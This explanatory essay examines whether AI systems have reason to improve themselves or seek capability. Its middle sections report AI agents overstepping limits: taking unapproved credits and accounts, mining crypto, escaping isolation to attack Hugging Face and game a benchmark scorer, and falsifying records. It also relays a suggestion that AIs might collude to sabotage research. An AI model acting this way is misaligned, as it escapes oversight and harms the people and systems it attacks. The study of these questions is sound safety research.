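An AI could also look for improvements that pose little or no risk to its goal. Readers of the shorter version that Salib posted on the Alignment Forum suggested faster processors, more memory, a more accurate picture of the world, and narrow AIs to use as tools. One pointed out that people improve themselves through practice and medication without much fear of becoming someone else. An AI could likewise add something like a calculator or a search engine and leave its core reasoning alone. After enough of these additions, it might be capable enough to check whether a deeper change was safe.

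Salib agrees that some improvements are less risky but thinks they are also less likely to transform what an AI can do. He warns that even a change in speed could alter a system's priorities. He cites Bostrom's example of a computer copy of a human brain that runs much faster than the original. The outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, so it might solve problems differently and spend its time on different things. An AI that had learned to care about managing its computing resources could find that running faster directly conflicted with that goal. Salib adds that an AI might have to build a chip factory to improve its hardware, which people would probably notice.

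An AI might not need a new factory to get more hardware, since it could rent computers or break into them. But if it accepted new processors and refused every change to its own software, it could achieve more each year even though its capability, with resources held fixed, had plateaued.

An AI could also copy itself, which leaves its software unchanged. Salib objects that if an AI wants to bend metal itself, each copy will want to do its own bending and will compete with the original. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members want, as companies and governments sometimes do. A reader replied that an AI could delete its copies once they had finished a task and forbid them to copy themselves, which would give their goals little time to drift apart. The reader thought an AI under competitive pressure would probably accept the remaining risk.

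An AI could also try to protect its goals by changing itself a little at a time and keeping backups, but something other than the changed AI would have to decide when to restore one. Salib argues that a version whose goal had changed wouldn't want to go back, because going back would defeat its new goal. The original could keep that decision for itself by running the changed version as a test copy, but it would then need to recognise a changed goal in a system more capable than itself.

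These replies weaken the claim that an AI would refuse all improvement. Better tools and knowledge of the world can make an AI considerably more capable without retraining. Salib's argument is strongest for major changes to the parts of a system that produce its goals.

### Proving that a change is safe

A careful enough AI could refuse any change it had not proved worthwhile. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed the Gödel machine on this principle. *Gödel Machines* explains that the machine's initial software includes axioms describing its hardware, its own code and its utility function, along with a proof searcher that looks for a proof that some rewrite of the code would be useful. When the searcher finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite. The machine can rewrite any part of its code. Schmidhuber says in *2006* (2007), a review of the history of AI, that a rewrite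 could even destroy the proof searcher.

The proof has to show both that the new code is better than the old and that adopting it now is better than searching further. Suppose the depot's program were a Gödel machine and found a rewrite that would raise deliveries from 900 to 940. A longer search might find one that reached 960, so the program would have to prove that switching now was still the better choice. For this reason Schmidhuber calls every rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. The guarantee depends on the axioms being correct. If they described the roads wrongly, the machine could prove that a bad route-finder was good.

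A Gödel machine evaluates each rewrite of its code with its current utility function, so it would adopt a new goal only if it could prove that doing so served the old one. This answers Salib's worry only for a system whose goal somebody has written down. If a system learned its goal in training, neither the system nor its developers can state that goal as the axiom such a proof needs.

The machine also passes up any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, however large, so it could remain at its starting level indefinitely. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, written in 2006, Schmidhuber acknowledged that no practical implementation existed yet and that one would probably need carefully chosen axioms and a well-chosen proof searcher.

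It is harder to prove that a new version is safe when that version will also act on proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates successors like itself and needs to know that they will keep to its objective. Suppose the agent acts only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the act is safe, and is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check each of the successor's acts in advance, because the point of building it is to find plans that the agent can't. The agent therefore needs to prove in general that if the successor proves from T that an act is safe, then the act is safe.

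Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this. It applies to any statement φ and any reasonably strong set of axioms T:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

Suppose an agent could prove that if the claim "it is safe to delete the depot's address list" can be proved from its own axioms, then the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then also prove the claim itself. The same holds for every other act, so an agent that could prove that all such proofs are correct could prove that every act is safe, including disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless. An agent with sound axioms therefore can't prove in this way that it should trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This is called the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine meets the same obstacle if its case for a rewrite depends on trusting whatever the new version will later prove.

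The agent may be able to prove that a weaker set of axioms is trustworthy and build a successor that uses them. But that successor could fully trust only a successor with even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Despite this obstacle, an agent could prove some things about new software. For example, it could prove that a particular route-finder always visits every address, because the route-finder doesn't act on proofs of its own. A comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about later research on tiling agents, suggests keeping the top level of an AI's learning algorithm fixed while the rest becomes more capable. Such an AI would never need to trust a complete replacement for itself, and it might still become very powerful.

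An agent that accepts good odds doesn't need proof that a change will preserve its goal, just as people trust colleagues without proving that all their conclusions are true. Proof matters more to an agent that expects to change itself many times. To have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through 1,000 changes, it needs about 99.999% confidence in each one, and testing alone is unlikely to provide that. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a reason for a very cautious AI to avoid a long series of deep changes, but it gives an AI that accepts good odds much less reason to avoid its next change.

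### A plateau near human level

Salib's prediction about progress depends on when an AI gains three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved version. The abilities could appear in six orders, two of which have the same result.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people, according to Salib |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
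| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers "see risk, improve, align" by far the most likely order, because he expects easier abilities to appear first. To see the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs the skills of a leading AI researcher. Alignment looks harder still, since there seem to be many ways to build a capable AI, few of which would make it aligned. Human abilities fit this ranking. Most people can follow the plot of a film about dangerous AI, very few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4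 could also explain the risk but didn't seem very good at AI research. Newer models have begun to do such research under human direction.

He adds that the other orders would often be good news if they were likely. For example, if alignment were easier than improving AI, people should soon solve it, because they can already improve AI.

He predicts from the likely order that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Such AIs would understand the danger but be no better than people at removing it. The plateau would last until somebody solved alignment. If people solved it first, they could align the existing AIs and let them improve safely. AIs that solved it first would resume improving in pursuit of their own goals.

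An AI that understands the risk could still take it. Its choice would depend on its odds, its goal and its alternatives, and Salib's ordering of abilities doesn't establish any of these. The ordering also assumes that abilities develop together. In the shorter version of his paper, Salib acknowledges that a narrow AI built to improve AI might do so superbly without any awareness of its situation, much as a chess engine plays chess. He calls this extremely dangerous, though he wouldn't count it as self-improvement because people would be directing the work.

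Careless systems would also affect careful ones. If nine AIs held back and a tenth improved itself, the tenth might soon be able to take resources from the others. A careful AI that expected this would place less value on staying as it is, perhaps 20 instead of 100, and might then accept a risk of changing its goals that it would otherwise have refused.

Salib thinks AIs could overcome this problem by agreeing to hold back together. This may be feasible because there may be only a few of them at first, and they might let one another inspect their code or, if they were exact copies, predict one another's choices. He suggests they might even stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting researchers' data, planting bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results to misdirect their work. They would have a motive because each new model could replace them.

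Inspecting code would build trust only if AIs could read one another's goals in it, which Salib notes may be hard. Much the same problem is supposed to make them fear their successors. AIs that could read goals well enough to trust one another could probably also check an improved version of themselves, and would then have less reason to avoid improving themselves. Exact copies don't need to read one another's code, but an agreement among copies wouldn't bind AIs from other companies.

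Developers could also keep improving AIs without the AIs' consent, since they choose the training data and the objective function and decide when to train a new model. Salib recognises that people might push AI beyond human level themselves and so waste the chance to solve alignment during a pause. To cause a plateau against their developers' wishes, AIs would have to refuse the work or successfully sabotage it. Refusal would have a greater effect as companies rely more on AI for research, but people and more compliant models could still do the work. If developers keep raising capability this way, that doesn't refute Salib's claim about what AIs have reason to do, because the AIs didn't make the decision.

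Like the incentive to improve, the incentive to refuse depends on how far into the future an AI's goal extends. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's coding task loses nothing if next year's model has different goals.

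## Whether present AI agents seek capability as a means

Most of today's AI agents work on tasks that last minutes or hours, which leaves them little time to benefit from becoming more capable. They may still benefit from things they weren't given, such as another team's budget, a restricted account or information about how a test works. Researchers ran controlled experiments in 2025 and 2026 to test whether agents would seek such things. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so in a much larger case that nobody had planned.

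### What would count as evidence

The depot's program would be seeking capability as a means if it took over the accounts department's computer without permission so that it could use the extra computing power to find better routes. But similar behaviour can have other causes. The manager might have told the program to use any machine it could find. A language model that reads a prompt about an AI fighting to survive may simply continue the story. A program might also exploit a flawed score, for instance by recording late parcels as on time, which would improve its score but not its routes. Exploiting a score can overlap with seeking capability, since a program may need new access before it can tamper with the score.

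Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They could leave the accounts computer within reach but make it useless for planning routes. If the program still took it over, usefulness wasn't the reason. *SchemeArena* (2026) similarly tests the effect of instructions by giving agents harmless tasks and varying how strongly the prompt hints that they should pursue a longer-term goal such as self-preservation. Runs without hints show what agents do unprompted, and those with detailed hints show what they are able to do.

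### Written answers and simulated worlds

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks, tests whether a model's answers contain reasoning associated with instrumental goals, such as evading shutdown, hacking computers or running copies of itself. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used it to test 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from successive stages of its training. Another model judged whether each answer contained such reasoning. The share that did was 25% after OLMo had learned to imitate example answers and 38% after it had learned from comparisons between answers. The share peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded OLMo for answers a program could check, and fell to 12% by the end of that stage.

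If rewarding a model for success steadily increased its tendency to pursue instrumental goals, the rate should have kept rising. The rate for a larger version of the model was also lower at the end (22%) than at the start (36%). Harmful wording in the prompts didn't explain the pattern. The exact rates are less reliable, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, although they agreed on 88% at the end. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do in that situation.

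In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had agents move around a simulated grid. The agents used energy at every step and died when they ran out. The prompt listed what they could do, including gathering energy, sharing it and killing another agent to take its energy, but never told them to survive. In one experiment, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents in similar surroundings kept exploring.

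In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with little energy and no source of more. Of the eight models they tried, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%, and the other five never did. When the researchers added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

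Masumori and Ikegami think the drop in GPT-4o's attacks suggests that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But if one sentence can remove most of the attacks, the model may have been producing whatever suited the scene. The samples also seem to have been very small. They don't give the number of trials, but all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, as they would be with six trials per condition. GPT-4o's attacks would then have dropped from five to one.

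In their last experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told each agent to collect treasure to the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied, so the larger models mostly put the task before survival. An agent that abandons its task to survive isn't clearly using survival as a means to the task. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival-oriented habits from human writing, which differs from Omohundro's explanation.

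### Shortcuts in office tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, ran the experiment that comes closest to isolating usefulness. They gave agents seven realistic office tasks on a computer, each with an approved way to finish and a shortcut. In one, an agent had to keep a team's cloud services running despite a budget shortfall. It could scale the services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included using a more privileged account and disabling the controls that would shut down a training run.

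Each of ten models attempted every task three times under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the computer's state afterwards, so the result didn't depend on what the agent claimed. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows how the rate varied. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the counts for the first and last conditions, and the other counts follow from the differences they report and the overall total.

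| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential wording | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
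| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. An instrumental incentive would produce that difference, but a general preference for forbidden accounts or spare credits would not. Blocking the approved route had the largest effect, presumably because the shortcut was then the only way to finish. Telling agents that success was critical had no effect.

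The records of individual runs also support this conclusion. In 83 of the 86 cases, an audit by other AI models found that the agent had used the shortcut to advance its task. In 74 of those 83, it had first tried the approved route. The other three of the 86 seem to have been errors by the scoring program.

Agents did not take the shortcut in more than 80% of runs, even when the approved route was blocked. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When the budget task had no approved solution, GPT-5.5 reported that it was still 500 credits short and stopped. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits and wrote that the finance department could sort out the accounts later.

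Small changes in the instructions affected behavior here too. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles cut this to 4 of 18, as did a clearer statement of the rule and an approved way to record that the task was stuck. So the agents' tendency to acquire extra means depended partly on whether they had an acceptable way to leave the task unfinished.

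In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested for a more deliberate behaviour, scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that users don't share. They gave agents opportunities to scheme in four realistic settings where an agent might seek resources or protect itself. Elstner reports that the rate was near zero except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. The researchers could produce high rates by adding prompt text they had designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness, but instructions from commercial agent software rarely had this effect.

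### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Agents have also acquired resources in ways nobody was testing for. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME when the agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to and set off the team's security alarms. The team's paper, which Tom's Hardware quotes, says the agent diverted computing power from training and calls its unauthorised actions "instrumental side effects".

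Cryptocurrency could help an agent pursue many different goals, because it can pay for computers and services. But these accounts don't show what ROME would have bought or how money would have helped with its task. An agent that wanted to become more capable would also have had a reason not to interfere with its training, since training was how its developers were improving it.

### The Hugging Face incident

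In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit software weaknesses. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was mainly responsible, that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI's technical report says the behaviour began more than two months earlier and treats the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

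Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 took part in the attack.

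Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they tried to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. An early account by Fortune (2026) said the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A month later, METR instead thought that the agents had already worked out the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

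The agents acquired access and knowledge as means of exploiting a score, and nothing suggests that they valued either for its own sake. Agents with many different tasks joined the same projects because a general way to fool the scorer would help all of them. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, but every task belonged to the same benchmark, so the agents' goals varied much less than those in Omohundro's argument.

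Their behaviour also resembles that of the agents in *Instrumental Choices*, which most often took the shortcut when they had no approved way to succeed. The agents in the incident went much further. One coordinated hundreds of others, and together they reached results that none could have reached alone. Some took risks with their own tasks to learn things that would help the group, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

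METR's reading of the motive is well informed but provisional. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Because the records were so long, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the account notes this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

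The agents' stated reasons also don't explain why training made them willing to act this way. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR says outside researchers would need to reproduce the behaviour with the same models and check how often similar incidents occurred in training to find out why. They might also retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

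### The UK institute's count

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and caused no harm that the institute knows of.

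Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of anything. The rate of 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, is therefore not an estimate of how often the models would do this in ordinary use. It also includes any action beyond the scope of the test, whether or not the action gave the agent new means. Some actions did provide new means, by leaving behind accounts and materials that later agents could have used.

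### Means for one task and lasting improvement

None of these cases shows an agent making lasting improvements to its own capabilities without being asked. The agents took credits, computing power, access and information, but they didn't retrain themselves or rewrite the software they ran on.

Some agents have come somewhat closer to seeking capability as a means. The accounts that agents left behind in AISI's test could have saved later agents some work. In the Hugging Face incident, agents spent several days building a shared store of findings that newcomers could start from. One agent arrived about ten hours after the first messages, received a summary of the work so far and then organised much of what followed. The group became more capable as its knowledge grew, even though each agent's model stayed the same. But most of that knowledge was about one benchmark and would have been little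 use elsewhere.

*Instrumental Choices* also includes a task that tests whether an agent seeks an advantage that lasts beyond one session. An agent resolving support tickets could pass information to the next day's session through an approved channel or leave hidden notes for itself. This task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 shortcuts, so at most 13 of the 240 attempts at the ticket task involved a shortcut. Such notes might help a later session with its tickets but would hardly make it better at work in general.

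The agents in that study had little reason to do more, because each run allowed at most half an hour of working time. If an agent could make itself 20% faster by spending five minutes on its own software, the change would let it get more done only if it had more than thirty minutes left, by the same formula as for the five-day courses. Even an agent that saw the opportunity immediately should have declined it. The study therefore can't show whether agents would seek lasting improvement when they had enough time to benefit from it.

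### The argument from missing evidence

Some critics think the lack of such cases counts against the whole argument. If almost any goal gives a reason to seek power and capability, they say, today's models should already reach that conclusion. The idea is easy to think of and appears often in their training text. Models also make many mistakes, so some should overestimate their chances and try to gain power. At the very least, models should often consider the idea in their reasoning and reject it as unrealistic.

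Defenders reply that today's models are too weak, and their preferences too inconsistent, for the incentive to have much effect. They expect it to appear in systems that plan over longer periods and have a real chance of success. Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking support part of this reply, because an agent that cares only about a short task doesn't meet them. But the reply makes the argument harder to test. It would violate the rules of probability to let evidence from present models support the argument but never count against it.

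How much the missing evidence should count depends on how likely it was to appear. Suppose you think present agents are equally likely to have or lack a substantial incentive to improve themselves, and that if they lack one, researchers would have had only a 1% chance of finding clear signs of one by now.

- If an incentive would have had a 60% chance of producing clear signs, finding none should lower your probability from 50% to 29%.
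- If it would have had only a 15% chance, because the agents have short tasks and few opportunities, finding none should lower it to 46%. Finding clear signs would have raised it to 94%.

Defenders can therefore consistently treat the lack of evidence so far as weak evidence against their view, even though a clear case of an agent seeking capability as a means would strongly support it. But they have to accept that this lack will count more against them as agents get longer tasks and better opportunities to seek capability.

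In the experiments, agents sometimes took an extra resource when it was useful within a short task, and they usually made the reason clear. In 78 of the 83 shortcuts that the audit confirmed in *Instrumental Choices*, the agent's ordinary messages linked the shortcut to its task. If agents were also seeking lasting improvement, some of them would probably mention it. But written records may become less reliable as agents get better at altering them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated.

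Critics also attribute the missing evidence to training, which teaches language models to act as helpful assistants. An office worker doesn't usually plan to take over the company. On this view, a much more capable model might do the same work better without becoming more ambitious. Defenders can answer that people's ambitions often change with their opportunities, and that a clerk who became president would start to think about power differently.

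It is still unclear whether greater ability makes agents seek more means to their goals. In the treasure experiment the larger models kept to their task, and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in the office tasks. Yet a highly capable research model led the attack on Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 took most of the actions AISI counted. These last two models were working on hacking tasks with weakened safeguards, so their behaviour may reflect those conditions as much as their ability. A better test would give models of different ability the same long series of tasks, let them keep improvements from one task to the next, and include a condition in which those improvements were useless.

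## How returns to research effort decide whether growth speeds up, slows or stops

Suppose a future agent has months to work, keeps every improvement it makes, and spends a fixed share of its computing time on research to improve itself. Although its incentive to improve never weakens, its capability could double in less and less time, rise steadily, or rise too slowly for its owners to notice. The outcome depends on how much capability each hour of research adds, and on how that amount changes as the agent improves.

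### From Bostrom's ratio to an equation

*Superintelligence* defines the rate at which a system becomes more intelligent as optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. If 10 units of effort meet a recalcitrance of 5, the system gains 2 points a month. If recalcitrance then rises to 20, the same effort yields half a point a month. An incentive to improve can increase the effort, but it doesn't make the next improvement easier to find.

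Recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, could fall or rise as AI advances. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that in industries whose costs fall exponentially, production also grows exponentially. Their steady progress may therefore only reflect growing effort, so it doesn't show that improvement stays easy. Work to optimise a system also often brings smaller returns as effort accumulates.

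The economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated online in late 2008 whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve themselves very quickly. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who suggested that an advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one still, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the central unknown as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system gains by using the products of its thinking to build faster computers or better algorithms. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that historical evidence could count against that curve.

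Economists have a standard curve of this kind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. With a constant k to set the pace, it is

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is how fast a technology improves. A is its current level, L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds to research output, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If the number of researchers stays the same, any β above zero makes each doubling of A take longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have kept growing only by increasing their research effort.

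An AI that does its own research changes this, because its research labour grows as it improves. Let A be the AI's capability, and suppose that an AI twice as capable does the work of twice as many researchers. A then takes the place of L, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Now λ measures how strongly capability adds to research output. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, which is roughly how many times capability doubles when total research so far doubles.

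The table shows three agents that have the same incentive to improve and differ only in β. Each starts with a capability of 1, with k = 1 per year and λ = 1.

| β | r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.29 |

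Each doubling of capability doubles the research that an agent can do in a year. When β is 1, the next doubling also needs twice as much research, so every doubling takes 0.69 years. When β is 2, the research needed grows faster than the agent's ability to do it, and capability rises by the same amount every year. When β is 0.5, ideas still get harder to find, but the agent's research ability grows faster than the research needed, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

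If a stronger incentive led an agent to double the share of its computing time spent on research, k would double and every time in the table would halve. Each doubling would still take longer than the last for the agent with β at 2, and less time than the last for the agent with β at 0.5.

### Slowdown without a ceiling, and growth without a limit

When r is below 1, capability keeps rising. The agent with β at 2 reaches a capability of 100 after 99 years and 1,000 after 999, and it can eventually reach any level. If β were 4, making r 0.25, the agent would reach 2 after about two years and four months, 4 after 21 years and 8 after 170. The model would produce a ceiling only if ideas became harder to find without limit as capability approached some fixed level, so that r fell to zero.

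"Slowdown" in this model means that each doubling takes longer than the last. The agent's yearly gain can still be constant or grow. With λ at 1, it is constant when r is 0.5 and grows when r is 0.8. An observer who measures the gain in points could therefore disagree with one who measures it in percentages about whether the agent is slowing down.

When r is above 1, the equation eventually stops describing anything real. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Capability is 400 after 1.9 years and 40,000 after 1.99 years, when the next doubling would take about a day. Long before then, the agent would lack the time to train and test its next version, so the equation does not give a realistic date for infinite capability.

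*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If capability I grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite within a time that can be calculated. It stays finite at all times if the rate is at most a × I^p, with p at 1 or below and a bounded value of a. In the model above, p is 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when r does, and the paper's formula also gives two years for the agent with β at 0.5. Genewein and colleagues call growth that becomes infinite in finite time hyperbolic. They note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before that point and produce an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows where those frictions would begin for automated AI research.

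### What r would mean for automated AI research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply the idea to a moment when AI systems can do all AI research and the amount of computer hardware stops growing. In their simplest example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can then run two AIs.

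Suppose one doubling of AI capability took two papers and two months, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next takes three papers, and the requirement keeps rising by half, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit within eight months. Good ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress slows in the first, where r (the returns to research effort) is about 0.63, and speeds up in the second, where r is about 1.7.

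Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson suppose that the computers that trained such an AI could run vast numbers of copies of it, so that software first doubles in a month. If r were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, and software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. They guess that leading AI systems improve at roughly this rate today, with growing hardware. If r were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the fifth would take less than five days.

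### How researchers estimate r

To estimate r from history, researchers compare how fast a technology improved with how fast the total research on it grew. If an algorithm's efficiency doubled every nine months while the total research on it doubled every 18 months, r would be 2. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, and add their own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

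| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI measured how much the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell between 2012 and 2022. It measured research effort by counting how many different people wrote papers covering both computer vision and deep learning, the technique behind modern neural networks. The uncertainty range for r was 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit both a slowdown and an acceleration. The true r would be higher if many newcomers to the field added little, because useful research would then have grown more slowly than the number of authors.

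The figure for algorithms in general is weaker still. Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Gains also vary widely around that median. On very large problems, close to half of the kinds of algorithm examined had barely improved in several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year. Progress in one field can therefore stop even when the average across fields is high.

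METR tried to measure more directly how much work progress takes, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, and that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole speedup took about 5,600 hours. But we can't tell from an average whether the later gains took more work than the early ones, which determines β.

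Eth and Davidson raise the historical estimates of r for two reasons, each of which might double it: the figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and better software also gives models new abilities. This takes their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made the historical gains while their supply of computing power was growing. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range again includes values on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson put the chance of accelerating progress on fixed hardware at between 30% and 60%.

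### Computing power, time, data and energy

An example shows the reason for the last adjustment. Suppose an AI company triples its research staff and its computing power every year, and its algorithms become three times as efficient every year. If people and computers contribute equally, total research effort also triples, and r is 1. Now suppose the supply of computers stops growing. Tripling the researchers then raises total effort by a factor of only 1.7, the square root of 3, so the returns to extra researchers fall to 0.5. If the company replaced its staff with an AI while its supply of computers stayed fixed, r would therefore be 0.5 rather than 1.

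The returns would fall further if researchers and computers couldn't replace each other at all. If every new idea needed its own experiment, extra researchers would add nothing once all the computers were busy. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how far one can replace the other. They also cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other preliminary work, and 10% to the final training of models it released.

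Eth and Davidson give several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop progress. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Large numbers of AI researchers could design experiments better, find bugs before running them, and stop each run as soon as the result was clear. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Small experiments help less if the most useful discoveries concern abilities that appear only in large models, since experiments would then have to grow with the models.

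Some algorithms bring most of their benefit only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year for the largest models but by only 1.5 for small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithmic quality or computing power, whichever is lower. With 10 units of computing power, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 lifts capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate while capability stayed at 100 until computing power increased. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models only because their computing power was growing, and they might look for other kinds if that growth stopped.

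Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson calculate what happens if the first training run after automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months. If each run took 75% as long as the last, they would fit into eight months. Developers would have to use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training, which leaves less for improving the next model.

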